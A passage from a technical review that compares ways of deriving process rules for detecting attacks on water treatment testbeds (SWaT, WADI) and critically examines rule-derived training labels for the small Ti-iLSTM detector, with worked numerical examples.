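The first term lowers the threshold for rules about rare states. If a pump runs only 5% of the time and γ is 0.9, a rule about the running pump must hold in more than 4.5% of all seconds. The second term, θ, sets a minimum for every rule. To choose γ and θ, Feng and colleagues ran the rules on two further days of normal data, where every alarm is false. They kept the settings that gave the most rules while keeping the false alarm rate below a chosen limit and checking each row within one second.

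On SWaT, the method created 195 predicates. With at most one false alarm per 10,000 rows, it kept 5,805 rules, and with one per 1,000 it kept 17,737. A computer could check the larger set in 0.05 seconds per row. The results on the 2015 attack recording, with a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings as a further comparison, were:

| Detector | Attack rows flagged | Normal rows flagged | Attacks counted as detectable |
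|---|---|---|---|
| 38 design rules | 75.9% | 0.51% | 18 of 36 |
| Neural network, strict threshold | 7.3% | 0.04% | 6 of 36 |
| Neural network, loose threshold | 62.1% | 0.57% | 11 of 36 |
| 5,805 mined rules | 70.9% | 0.03% | 19 of 36 |
| 17,737 mined rules | 78.8% | 0.12% | 33 of 36 |

The lower false alarm rate is the more convincing result. The design rules flagged about 2,000 normal rows, and the smaller mined set flagged about 120. The count of 33 attacks is less convincing because an attack counts as detectable if the share of its rows that raise an alarm is higher than the false alarm rate. With the larger set, two alarms in an attack of 1,000 rows would be enough. The average share of rows flagged in each attack is a fairer measure of the improvement. It was 49% for the larger set and 30% for the design rules.

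When θ dropped from 0.32 to 0.08, the number of detected attacks rose from 19 to 33. At 0.32, the method discards every rule about a situation that occurs less than 32% of the time. Many attacks apparently break rules about less common situations, and those rules have the least evidence behind them.

Feng and colleagues give examples of mined rules only for WADI. One is that if pump 1_P_002 is off, pumps 1_P_004 and 1_P_006 are off too. This rule flagged 95% of the rows in a two-pump attack that the design rules had missed, with no false positives. But the pumps happened to follow the same schedule, so the rule may stop being true when an operator runs one of them for maintenance.

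About 65% of the SWaT rules connect stages that are not neighbours. Feng and colleagues count this as a strength, because the rules can reveal attacks visible only in the behaviour of the whole plant. Maiti and colleagues see a risk, because raw water quality varies and pumps fail, and no sample of the plant's log is sure to include all these conditions.

The standby pump P102 was off throughout SWaT's normal recording, so under Feng and colleagues' definition any X implies "P102 is off". Many mined rules can include this condition in their Y, and they all break at once when the pump starts for a legitimate reason. Such events were rare enough in the attack recording to leave the false alarm rate at 0.12%, but a plant that rotates its pumps every month would get these false alarms regularly.

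The method also assumes that the log contains no attacks. Feng and colleagues suggest recording it while the plant is cut off from the corporate network. A third limit is that some thresholds depend nonlinearly on several sensors. The method found no threshold predicates for several actuators, and a more flexible regression found more predicates but caused more false alarms.

### Fitting known physics to the data

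Nijsse and colleagues got between five and nine rules for SWaT instead of thousands. They limited the rules to two forms chosen in advance, the flow residual and the tank balance, and used the data only to find which devices belong together and what numbers to use in each rule.

The rules were fitted on about 20 hours of normal data. For the flow rule, a program pairs an actuator with a flow meter if the actuator's state splits the meter's readings into two tight groups, each state has enough rows, and little flow remains when the actuator is off. One resulting rule is that FIT201 shows its nominal flow when P101 is on and no flow when P101 is off.

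The program fits each tank balance by sparse regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful meters towards zero. It keeps balances that explain at least 60% of the variation in the level changes (R² ≥ 0.60). This threshold is low for a law of physics because a level moves by only a few millimetres in the five seconds between rows, so sensor noise makes up a large part of the variation.

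With these settings, the program found three flow rules and two balances. Nijsse and colleagues then relaxed the settings to allow an R² as low as 0.40, fewer supporting rows and more remaining flow, and the program found six flow rules and three balances. The share of normal rows that broke a rule rose from 0.21% to 0.36%. They relaxed the settings after the first rules missed the ten-hour attack on the filtration stage, so they already knew about the test attacks when they chose the new settings. A plant that has never been attacked could not tune its rules this way.

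The mined rule for FIT201 omits P102 because that pump never ran in the normal data. An engineer would have included it, as the third rule in Adepu and Mathur's list does.

The approach depends on flow meters and water. On HAI, a testbed built around a boiler and a steam turbine, the program found no flow rules and only three weak balances.

### Setting the tolerance

Nijsse and colleagues used another 20 hours of normal data to set a tolerance for each rule:

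tolerance = 1.5 × the 99.9th percentile of |residual|

The 99.9th percentile is the value that 99.9% of the residuals stay below. The calibration data had about 14,200 rows, so about 14 had a larger residual. If the percentile for a tank balance were 2 mm, the tolerance would be 1.5 times that, or 3 mm. If the largest residual were used instead, a single faulty reading could determine the tolerance. The factor of 1.5 leaves room for normal variation that did not occur during the 20 hours.

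If the plant ran unusually smoothly during the hours used for calibration, the tolerance will be too tight and cause false alarms. If the data include SWaT's start-up, when its tanks were empty, the tolerance may be so wide that attacks stay within it, which is one reason to discard the first six hours.

The tolerance applies to each five-second step, so an attacker can stay within it by changing the reported level slowly. With a tolerance of 3 mm, an attacker who shifted the reported level by a further 2 mm at each step would move it by 1.4 m in an hour.

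The false alarm rate is also too high for a control room. A plant that logs a row every five seconds produces 17,280 rows a day, so a rate of 0.36% means about 62 false alarms a day. Nijsse and colleagues built the rules to screen training data that several plants contribute to a shared detector. The false alarms did no harm there, because they reject a batch only if more than 1% of its rows break a rule. A live alarm would need a wider tolerance or a requirement that the violation last for several rows.

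Other methods set the tolerance differently. Adepu and colleagues used a fixed tolerance of 5 mm for tank levels in their Scadman monitor. Feng and colleagues have no single tolerance. Their margin around each switching threshold partly serves as one, and testing on two extra days of normal data limits false alarms from the rule set as a whole.

### Recovering the controller's logic

If the PLC code is available, software can derive control-logic rules directly from it. CoToRu, for instance, parses the code into a state-transition table and generates rules from the table. But the code is often unavailable. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that several state-owned operators they worked with classify it as confidential and are not allowed to show it even to security contractors. Some code belongs to the vendor, and even the operator cannot see it.

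SRLR therefore works from a controller's inputs and outputs. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data instead of fitting the coefficients of a given formula. A recurrent neural network proposes formulas symbol by symbol. SRLR computes how well each formula predicts the controller's output, then trains the network on the best ones so that it proposes better formulas.

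Such a search easily produces formulas that are long, accurate and wrong. Zhou and colleagues penalise complexity and, on the assumption that the worst-fitting data points are outliers, drop a small share of them. To test this, they applied a known smoothing formula to SWaT data and added artificial outliers. The true formula was

y(t) = 0.8x(t) + 0.16x(t−1) + 0.032x(t−2)

With both safeguards, SRLR recovered the coefficients 0.7985, 0.1628 and 0.0305. Without them, its formula was nearly twice as complex, multiplied and divided readings by one another, and fitted much worse.

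Controllers can also operate in several modes, each with its own formula. SRLR finds the modes one at a time. It fits a formula to part of the data, assigns all the points the formula predicts well to one mode, and repeats this on the remaining points. It assumes that each mode lasts a minimum number of time steps, so that it doesn't scatter single points across modes. For controllers that use integrals and derivatives, it searches for the formula in the frequency domain, where these operations become multiplication and division.

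Zhou and colleagues tested SRLR on systems with several modes only in simulation. In a simulated controller for the frequency of a power grid, SRLR found both modes and put the switch between them at 0.0979, compared with the true value of 0.1. On SWaT, where pumps and valves are mostly on or off, they used a simpler version that looks for a function of the current and earlier sensor readings that is positive when the actuator is on and negative when it is off. The search took 4.08 hours and produced 15 rules that held throughout the normal data.

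One of the published rules is for MV302, a valve in the ultrafiltration stage. It contains a sum of flows and a tank level that is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of the result. Assuming the on/off step applies to the whole expression, the rule reduces to

MV302 is open when DPIT301 > 0.0115 × LIT301

DPIT301 measures the pressure drop across the membranes, and LIT301 measures the level of the tank that feeds them. An engineer seems to have little reason to program a valve to compare a pressure with a tank level. More probably, the pressure rises because the valve is open and water is flowing, and the formula predicts the valve's state from this effect. An operator can read such a rule, but it is not the controller's logic.

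This limits what the rules can detect. Zhou and colleagues report that SRLR also found a relation between MV101 and FIT101, but that relation still holds when an attacker forces the valve open.

Zhou and colleagues sort the 36 SWaT attacks into three types:

| Attack type | Attacks | How SRLR can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker changes an actuator's state | 19 | The formula predicts a different state |
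| Attacker falsifies a sensor that is linked to an actuator | 6 | The formula and the actuator disagree |
| Attacker falsifies a sensor with no such link | 11 | Only through a range check on the sensor |

SRLR assumes that sensor readings have not been falsified, because Zhou and colleagues designed it against attackers who alter a controller's program or firmware. By their count, 17 of the 36 SWaT attacks violate this assumption. For the 11 in the last row, they added a separate rule that raises an alarm when, for example, the LIT301 reading falls outside 780 to 1,020 mm. This rule would miss a false reading inside the range.

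Zhou and colleagues report one set of scores for all SWaT attacks together: a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.833. The best of nine other detectors reached an F1 of 0.760. If an alarm at any point in an attack counts as detecting all of it, the F1 rises to 0.930. For every detector, they tried all possible alarm thresholds on the test data and reported the best result, so scores should be lower in a plant, where the threshold has to be chosen beforehand. They also give a false alarm rate of 0.68%, but the precision implies a rate of about 0.2%, so the two reported figures probably come from different thresholds.

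Only the simulated power grid has separate scores for each type of attack. The F1 was 0.998 when attackers injected false controller outputs, 0.996 when they changed the controller's settings and 0.982 when they switched the controller off for short periods. All three attacks target the controller and leave the sensors alone, which is the situation SRLR was built for.

Some false alarms on SWaT came from the MV101 rule, because the valve or its meter responded late. Another came during recovery from an attack. Zhou and colleagues consider such alarms justified. They also say that SRLR cannot recover logic with dozens of conditional branches or advanced control methods that solve an optimisation problem at every step.

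### Altered control programs

The methods so far learn only from normal data, so they have no examples of violations. In *Learning from Mutants*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun produce such examples by making many small changes to SWaT's control code. They run each altered version, called a mutant, on the plant's simulator and record the sensor data. Together with data from the original program, this gives them both normal and abnormal traces without an attack on a real plant.

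A mutant may behave exactly like the original program for a long time, for instance if the altered instruction applies only when a tank is nearly empty. Labelling all the data from mutants as abnormal would therefore give the classifier identical readings under both labels. In a preliminary experiment, the three researchers had relied on manual work, simple linear classifiers and very little data. For the full study, they generated the data automatically and labelled them systematically.

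They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of examples. They used a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples, so that the boundary could be curved. To check that the boundary describes a lasting property of the plant, they used statistical model checking, which runs a system repeatedly and calculates the confidence that a property holds.

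The learned model detected 85% of 55 attacks that tampered with the network or the control code. Since the attacks also took place in the simulator, this figure gives little indication of how the model would handle sensor noise, wear or leaks in the real plant. An operator also learns less from the model than from a rule in the usual sense, because it shows that a combination of readings lies on the wrong side of the boundary but not which valve or pump is responsible. Feng and colleagues add that the model relates sensors only to each other, not to actuators.

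The main obstacle to using the method is that it needs the controllers' source code and a simulator that runs the code faithfully. SUTD has both for SWaT, but a utility has neither if its vendor keeps the code secret.

### Rules that a language model puts into words

*System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a sensor pattern can be normal with one setting of valves and pumps and abnormal with another. Its system, SCDT, uses the language model GPT-5-mini but gets its numerical rules from conventional statistics.

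SCDT cuts the normal log into windows of 30 samples and records the state of all actuators at the start of each. It describes each sensor's behaviour in a window with 13 numbers, including the lowest and highest value, the average, and the slope in the first, middle and last third. For each sensor and each combination of actuator states, a clustering program groups similar windows into modes of normal operation. The rule for a mode is the range from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile for each of the 13 numbers.

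SCDT accepts a new window as normal if it fits inside the ranges of any mode that belongs to the current actuator states. This test alone would be too strict, because about 12% of normal windows would fall outside at least one range if the 13 numbers were independent. SCDT also accepts a window if its overall distance from the centre of a mode is not much larger than that of nearly all training windows. SCDT raises an alarm if any sensor fails both tests.

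Before the system goes into operation, GPT-5-mini turns the statistics into sentences about how a sensor should behave under given conditions, such as when a certain valve is open. During operation, it explains alarms by comparing the current window with those sentences. It decides whether the window is normal or anomalous only when the numerical tests are inconclusive, for example because a combination of actuator states never occurred in training. In *LEARN-TS*, by contrast, the language model uses rules that people have written.

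Woo and colleagues show how this works on an attack in which someone forces MV101 open until T101 overflows. SCDT raised its main alarm about 80 seconds after the attack began. The language model described the level at LIT101 as rising and unstable, and it named MV101, the actual target, and P101 as the devices to examine. The normal log contains no windows with both an open valve and a very high level, so the ranges probably reflect the control logic that prevents this combination, even though they were derived without access to the code.

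The system classified LIT101 as unrelated to P102, although the two are related in the plant. The pump never changed state in the data, so the data could not show its effect on the sensor.

On SWaT, SCDT had a precision of 96.2%, a recall of 83.1% and an F1 of 89.2%, the highest F1 of the eleven detectors compared. It came second on the other two datasets, with an F1 of 58.3% on WADI and 73.3% on HAI. On WADI, it missed more than half of the anomalous windows. Woo and colleagues explain that some actuators there have a wide range of settings, which splits the log into very many combinations with few windows each. Estimates of the 0.5th percentile from so few windows are unreliable.

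The scores are based on windows rather than rows, so they are not directly comparable with those of Feng and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues. They also measure the whole system, so it is unclear how much the language model adds to detection. The model is more obviously useful for showing an operator where to look.

### Costs and upkeep

The papers give few figures for working time, so the entries on expert time below are estimates based on what each method requires of people.

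| Source of the rules | PLC code | Expert time | Typical false rule | After a change in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Not needed if the set points are documented | High | Correct on paper, slightly off in the plant | An engineer edits the affected rules |
| Association mining (Feng and colleagues) | Not needed | Low | A coincidence or a habit of the schedule | Record several new days and mine again |
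| Fitted physics (Nijsse and colleagues) | Not needed | Moderate, to choose the form of the rules | Leaves out equipment that was idle in the log | Refit on a day or two of data |
| Recovered logic (Zhou and colleagues) | Not needed | Low to moderate | Fits the data but is not the program | New log and about four hours of training |
| Altered programs (*Learning from Mutants*) | Essential, with a simulator | High at the start | True of the simulator only | Update the simulator and repeat |
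| Clusters and a language model (Woo and colleagues) | Not needed | Low | A range based on too few windows | New log, new clusters, new descriptions |

How much a change matters depends on the rule. Suppose the operators lower the Low marker of T101 from 500 to 450 mm. The hand-written rule that MV101 must be open at 500 mm would then raise a false alarm in every filling cycle until someone edits it. If they raise the marker to 550 mm instead, the old rule still holds but is too lenient, and the operators get no warning that it is out of date. Neither change affects the tank balance. If the operators install a stronger pump, the nominal flow in the flow rule is wrong, but the control-logic rules and the tank balance still work.

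Mining the log again is quick, but the new log has to be free of attacks. A utility whose controller had been running an altered program for weeks would learn the attacker's logic as normal. A log alone can't show whether a change in behaviour was an authorised update or an intrusion, so somebody has to confirm that each change was intended before the utility relearns the rules.

For these reasons, several researchers recommend combining the approaches. A study listed by CPS-VO, an online archive of research on cyber-physical systems, compared rules from the design of a water treatment plant with rules from its data and concluded that neither source was adequate alone. Maiti and colleagues wrote nine rules from SWaT's requirements to supplement a mined set. The nine rules detected four of the five classes of attack they had devised to evade the mined rules. The fifth class tampered with devices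 in different stages that the design does not connect, so no requirement covered them.

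## Turning rules into training labels

A process rule can serve as an alarm by itself. A program can also check each row of a plant's log against the rule, mark the rows that break it, and use the marks as labels to train a model. This labeling doesn't require knowing when, or whether, someone attacked the plant.

### Why real plants have few labels

Labelled attacks are rare in real plants. Goh and colleagues argue that a real facility could not supply an accurate dataset, because its staff cannot be sure whether a disturbance was a fault or an attack.

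*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points to records of trouble that plants already keep, such as automatic logs of emergency shutdowns and tripped breakers, and maintenance orders that show when somebody replaced or recalibrated a part. A utility can extract periods of abnormal operation from these records at almost no extra cost, but it gets only a handful of them because severe failures are rare.

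Shutdown logs also start too late for this purpose, because a safety interlock trips only when a reading crosses a limit. In Adepu and Mathur's attack on the raw water tank, the attacker fixed LIT101 at 790 mm. The log might contain an entry for the pump once it ran dry, but nothing for the long period when water left the tank and the level reading stayed the same.

### What attack annotations mark

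The SWaT researchers carried out the attacks in the dataset themselves and labelled the data by hand from their log. The log recorded the sensor or actuator under attack, the false value and the intended effect. The published file labels each row only "Normal" or "Attack", so it does not show which signal was false.

The marks show when someone issued a malicious command, according to MathWorks' *Time Series Anomaly Detection for Cyber Physical Systems in Secure Water Treatment*, a tutorial for the company's MATLAB software. The effect on the sensors can come later and outlast the command. Goh and colleagues also report that some attacks did not take effect immediately, and that they ran a few ten-minute attacks with only ten minutes between them.

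The mismatch can be large. The 12-minute attack on LIT101 produced about 720 rows marked "Attack", but recovery took nearly two hours and produced almost 7,000 disturbed rows marked "Normal".

The opposite error occurs when an attack changes nothing, as *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* found for 18 of the 41 attacks. A model can only learn to label such rows "Attack" from something unrelated, such as the chemical analysers' drift over those days. If a valve had jammed by itself during the recording, its rows would be labelled "Normal".

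### Labels from imperfect rules

Weak supervision is training on labels from imperfect sources, such as rules of thumb. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) gave the idea a general form in *Data Programming*. Experts write short programs, called labelling functions, that each label an example or abstain. The functions may be wrong and may contradict one another. A statistical model estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without any correct labels, and combines their votes into a probability for each label. The final model trains on these probabilities, so examples on which the functions disagree have less influence.

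Turning rules into training labels works best when the rules make unrelated errors, which tend to average out over a large dataset. If a rule is wrong in the same situation every time, its errors don't average out, and the final model is likely to learn them.

A simpler version leaves out the estimate of accuracy. *Graph-Based Deep Learning for Intelligent Detection of Energy Losses* (Olowookere, Oguntola and Odekanle, 2026) applies it to production records from the Volve oil field in the North Sea, which do not fully document theft and energy losses. The rules flag unexpected drops in production, pressures that do not fit the flow, and extreme ratios of gas to oil. A record counts as anomalous if at least one rule flags it.

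### The three Ti-iLSTM rules

Joshi and colleagues combine rules in the same way for stage 1 of SWaT. Their detector, Ti-iLSTM, is a neural network small enough to run on PLC-type hardware, and its training labels come from three rules:

- **Pump rule:** if P101 is on, the level at LIT101 should change measurably within a short time. A static level is anomalous.
- **Valve rule:** if MV101 reports that it is open, FIT101 should show flow. A reading near zero is anomalous.
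- **Freeze rule:** if an actuator such as P101 switches on or off, the sensor linked to it, such as LIT101, should respond. Little or no change across the switch is anomalous.

At each second t, the label is

y(t) = max(d_pump, d_valve, d_freeze)

where each d is 1 if the rule is broken and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 as soon as one rule is broken, so the formula is a logical OR.

All three rules have tolerances, which Joshi and colleagues say prevent sensor noise and short delays from producing false labels. They do not publish the tolerances or the length of the "short observation window" in the pump rule. The windows of 5, 10 and 20 rows that they report set how much history the network receives, not how much delay a rule allows.

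All three rules describe physical responses, although Joshi and colleagues call their target "logic-layer" anomalies. None compares an actuator's state with what the controller's program would have commanded. The pump rule also ignores the direction of the level change, so a level that rises while the pump is emptying the tank satisfies it.

### A worked example

Testing the rules by hand requires numbers for the tank. Antonioli and Tippenhauer (2015), in *MiniCPS*, presented a toolkit for simulating industrial control systems, and MiniCPS's *SWaT tutorial* uses it to simulate stage 1, with a pump that moves water at a constant rate whenever it is on. The code of this simulation gives T101 a cross-section of 1.5 m², an inflow of 2.55 m³/h through MV101 and an outflow of 2.45 m³/h through P101. Dividing the net flow by the cross-section gives the speed at which the level changes:

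| What is running | Net flow (m³/h) | Level change (mm per second) |
|---|---|---|
| P101 only | −2.45 | −0.454 |
| MV101 only | +2.55 | +0.472 |
| Both | +0.10 | +0.019 |

The tolerances in this example are invented. The level counts as static if it differs by less than 0.5 mm from the reading five seconds earlier, and a flow below 0.1 m³/h counts as near zero. The 0.5 mm tolerance is reasonable for this sensor. In three consecutive rows that MathWorks prints from the real recording, with no flow in or out, LIT101 reads 813.98, 813.91 and 814.14 mm, so noise alone moves the reading by up to 0.23 mm from one second to the next.

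In the first stretch, the system works as designed. P101 is on throughout, the level falls to the Low marker at 500 mm, and PLC1 opens the inlet valve. The flow meter registers the water three seconds later.

| Second | MV101 | FIT101 (m³/h) | LIT101 (mm) | Change over 5 s (mm) | Valve rule | Pump rule | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | 0 | 500.45 | −2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Closed | 0 | 500.00 | −2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
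| 3 | Open | 0 | 499.55 | −2.27 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Open | 0 | 499.09 | −2.27 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Open | 0 | 498.64 | −2.27 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Open | 2.55 | 498.19 | −2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Open | 2.55 | 498.20 | −1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Open | 2.55 | 498.22 | −1.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Open | 2.55 | 498.24 | −0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Open | 2.55 | 498.26 | −0.38 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Open | 2.55 | 498.28 | +0.09 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

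The freeze rule gives 0 in every row because the level was moving when the valve switched. The valve rule wrongly marks seconds 3 to 5, when the valve has opened but the water has not arrived. A waiting time would prevent this error, and Adepu and Mathur's hand-written rule for the same valve allows 12 seconds.

In the second stretch, P101 is on, MV101 is closed, and LIT101 gets stuck at 640 mm.

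| Seconds since the sensor stuck | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change over 5 s (mm) | −2.27 | −1.81 | −1.36 | −0.91 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pump rule detects the fault after four seconds and marks it for as long as P101 runs. If P101 stops, the pump rule no longer applies, and the freeze rule marks only the seconds around the switch. The label then returns to 0, although the sensor is still stuck.

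### When the inlet and the pump run together

The labels at seconds 10 and 11 are also false, and a short waiting time would not correct them. With the valve open and the pump on, inflow and outflow nearly cancel, so the level rises by only 67 mm an hour, or 0.19 mm in ten seconds and 1.1 mm in a minute. The pump rule therefore marks normal operation as anomalous until either device switches off.

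A longer window helps if the flows differ enough. At these rates, the level needs 27 seconds to move by 0.5 mm, so the change over a one-minute window would exceed the tolerance. But if the inflow were 2.47 m³/h instead of 2.55, the level would move by only 0.2 mm in a minute, and the rule would fail again.

The pump often runs while the valve is open. In MathWorks' sample rows, FIT401 measures 1.70 m³/h leaving tank T401 for reverse osmosis, and this flow hardly varies in normal operation. All of that water has to come through stage 1. To supply 1.70 m³/h on average, a pump that moves 2.45 m³/h has to run at least 69% of the time, and a valve that admits 2.55 m³/h has to be open at least 67% of the time. The pump must therefore run while the valve is open at least 36% of the time (69 + 67 − 100). The estimate is rough because it combines a measured flow with simulated pump rates, but it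 suggests that the pump rule, with the tolerances assumed here, would mark more than a third of normal operation as anomalous.

A much smaller tolerance would avoid most of these false labels. At 0.05 mm, however, the noise in a working sensor would usually count as a change, so the rule would mark little except readings that repeat exactly. An attacker could then avoid being marked by adding a few tenths of a millimetre of random variation to a false level reading.

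The freeze rule has a similar problem. When P101 stops while MV101 is closed, no water enters or leaves the tank, so the level should stay constant. If the program compares readings taken after the pump stops, it will label a normal stop as a frozen sensor.

The tank balance avoids both errors because it predicts how much the level should change. With both devices running, it predicts a rise of 0.09 mm in five seconds, which is about what a healthy sensor shows. With only the pump running, it predicts a fall of 2.27 mm, so a stuck sensor is easy to detect. It also needs the outflow at FIT201, which SWaT records. It would still miss a sensor that sticks while the flows are balanced, at least until one of the devices switches.

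### The label counts

Joshi and colleagues report how many rows received each label. The times in the table assume one row per second, which they say is SWaT's logging rate.

| | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Rows labelled normal | 16,500 | 109,092 |
| Rows labelled anomalous | 13,500 | 162,824 |
| Share labelled anomalous | 45% | 60% |
| Duration of the anomalous rows | 3.75 hours | 45 hours |
| Duration of the recorded attacks | At most 1 hour (July 2019 release) | 2.8 hours |

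Nijsse and colleagues count 1,996 attack rows at five-second intervals in WADI, or about 9,980 seconds of attack time. Even if the rules had marked every second of every attack, about 94% of the anomalous labels would fall outside the attacks.

Rule-derived labels are meant to differ from attack annotations, so a mismatch alone does not prove them wrong. Some violations probably occurred without an attack, and Joshi and colleagues do not say whether they used the first version of the WADI data, which still contains the plant's unstable periods. But a plant seems very unlikely to have broken basic physical relations 60% of the time. When Nijsse and colleagues checked seven fitted pump and valve rules on normal WADI data, only 0.14% of the rows broke any of them.

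More likely, the rules flag healthy operation. Under the tolerances assumed above, balanced flows could account for most of the 45% on SWaT. WADI's pumps, valves and tanks are different from SWaT's. Joshi and colleagues write that they applied the same feature mapping to WADI, but they do not list which of its signals stand in for P101 and LIT101. If they paired a pump with a tank it does not feed or empty, the pump rule would fire whenever that tank was idle. If they paired a pump with a wider tank than SWaT's, the level would move more slowly, and a tolerance chosen for SWaT might class normal movement as static.

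It is unclear where all 30,000 SWaT rows in the table came from. Joshi and colleagues name version 2 of the July 2019 release as their source, but that release covers only four hours, or 14,400 rows at one row per second. According to iTrust, version 2 only corrected how some fields were written.

Artificial data cannot explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues use the synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE), which creates extra examples of the rarer class by interpolating between existing ones. They say it adds anomalous examples, so all 16,500 normal rows should be real, and these alone are more than the whole release contains. They also apply SMOTE only to the training data. The 30,000 rows seem to be the test data, because the network's SWaT results cover 29,991 sequences, exactly the number that 30,000 rows yield with a window of ten. If these are the 30% they set aside,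 the full dataset had 100,000 rows, or about 28 hours.

They may have used another release or combined several, or their data may contain duplicated rows. They describe a dataset with 51 variables, which matches the 2015 recording, but two of the ten signals they selected for the network, AIT_302 and P3_STATE, are not in Goh and colleagues' list of the 51 signals from 2015. The source matters because the 2015 recording includes the tanks' first filling, when labels from a level rule are particularly hard to interpret.

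Joshi and colleagues report only the combined label, so readers cannot tell from their figures how many marks each rule produced. Counting each rule's marks on attack-free data would fill much of this gap. SWaT's seven normal days from 2015, excluding the start-up, would be suitable because nearly every mark there would be false.

### The case for the OR, and its price

Joshi and colleagues call combining the rules with OR a conservative design. One violation of a basic dependency is enough to label a row anomalous, so the label captures a subtle deviation even if the row satisfies all the other rules. They add that in water treatment, missing an anomaly is riskier than raising a false alarm.

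Their choice makes sense because each rule covers a different fault. If MV101 reports open and no water arrives, only the valve rule may be broken. A majority vote would require a second broken rule, so it would miss this fault and most others that the rules can detect. The statistical approach in *Data Programming* would not help much either, since it estimates each rule's accuracy from examples that several rules label.

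Combining rules with OR also accumulates their false labels, because each added rule can mark more rows but never unmark any. The share of healthy rows marked is at least that of the worst rule and at most the sum of the shares for all the rules. If the pump rule wrongly marks 36% of normal operation, the combined label is wrong for at least 36% of normal rows, however accurate the valve rule is. An operator can dismiss a false alarm, but a false label that recurs in every pumping cycle trains the network to treat a normal state as an anomaly.

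The formula also gives a 0 both when a rule applies and holds and when it does not apply. If P101 is off, MV101 is closed and nothing is switching, the label is always 0, even if the tank is leaking. So the OR preserves subtle violations only if one of the three rules describes them. The table compares the labels with attack annotations in specific situations.

| Situation | Attack annotation | Ti-iLSTM label | Is there a violation? |
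|---|---|---|---|
| LIT101 sticks by itself while P101 empties the tank | Normal | Anomalous | Yes |
| MV101 and P101 run together | Normal | Anomalous, if the tolerance is above the noise | No |
| Attacker sends "open" to a valve that is already open, with P101 off | Attack | Normal | No |
| Attacker makes LIT101 rise while P101 empties the tank | Attack | Normal | Yes |
| Attacker opens MV101 while T101 is full and P101 is off | Attack | Normal | Yes |

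In the last case, the label would remain normal even when the tank overflowed. The level would then stay constant while water flowed in, but the pump rule applies only when P101 is on.

Training labels could treat a rule that does not apply as a separate outcome, as Nijsse and colleagues do while an actuator is switching. Each row would be marked anomalous if a rule is broken, normal if at least one rule applies and none is broken, and unknown if no rule applies. A model could then train only on the rows that a rule had checked. With only three rules for one stage, however, much of the recording might be unknown.

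## What a network trained on rule labels learns

Anyone with the recording and the three rules can compute the rule-derived labels without a network. Joshi and colleagues trained a network, Ti-iLSTM, on these labels, and it reaches an F1 of about 0.98 on SWaT. This F1 measures how well the network agrees with the rules. The published scores do not show whether the network also detects attacks.

### From 51 signals to ten

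Joshi and colleagues wanted a network small enough for a PLC, so they first cut SWaT's 51 signals to ten. They started by dropping the less informative signal from each pair with a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9, which left about 20.

They then calculated a variance inflation factor (VIF) for each remaining signal:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the signal's variation that a linear regression on all the other signals explains. If the others explain 90% of it, the VIF is 10, and Joshi and colleagues treat any signal with a VIF above 10 as redundant. This step removes a signal that duplicates a combination of others, even if it doesn't closely resemble any one of them.

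Finally, they trained a random forest, a set of 200 decision trees that vote, to predict the rule-derived labels. They removed the least useful signal, trained again, and continued until ten were left:

- **Stage 1:** the inflow FIT101, the tank level LIT101 and the inlet valve MV101.
- **Stage 2:** the pH analyser AIT202, and AIT203, which tracks the disinfectant sodium hypochlorite.
- **Stage 3:** the pressure drop DPIT301, the tank level LIT301 and the valve MV302.
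- **Not among the 51 signals of 2015:** AIT_302 and P3_STATE. Joshi and colleagues describe P3_STATE as a pump's operating state, although Goh and colleagues use "P3" for the third stage.

The three rules use four signals, and one of them, P101, is missing from this list. FIT201, the flow meter downstream of that pump, is also missing. Joshi and colleagues don't say which step removed P101. The correlation filter is a likely candidate, because a pump's state and the flow downstream of it rise and fall together.

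Seven of the ten inputs appear in no rule, yet they were useful to the random forest for predicting the labels. They may indirectly show whether P101 is running, and they may also show which part of the recording a row comes from. SWaT's chemical analysers drift over days, so a model could use their readings to estimate when a row was recorded and learn that the labels were mostly anomalous during a certain period.

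### Sixteen memory cells

Ti-iLSTM is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that reads a sequence one row at a time and carries a memory from each row to the next. Its memory consists of 16 numbers, one per unit. Each unit has three gates, which are values between 0 and 1. At each row, the network recalculates the gates from that row's ten readings and the 16 outputs of the previous row.

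The forget gate sets how much of the old memory a unit keeps, and the input gate sets how much new information it adds:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

The unit calculates the candidate, a value between −1 and 1, from the same readings and outputs. If the old memory is 0.8, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate 0.2, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82. The output gate then sets how much of the memory the unit passes on. A unit whose forget gate stays near 1 could retain the information that MV101 opened three rows ago until the flow meter responds.

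After processing the last row, the network combines the 16 outputs into a probability that this row is anomalous. It raises an alarm if the probability is above 0.5.

The network is tiny, with 1,745 parameters that take up about 7 kilobytes at four bytes each. Each of its 16 units has four sets of parameters, one for each of the three gates and one for the candidate. A set has 10 weights for the readings, 16 for the previous outputs and a constant, or 27 in all. The units therefore have 16 × 4 × 27 = 1,728 parameters, and the final step adds 17. Processing a window of five rows takes about 8,600 multiplications, whereas the three rules need only a few comparisons per row.

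### Synthetic rows and chunks

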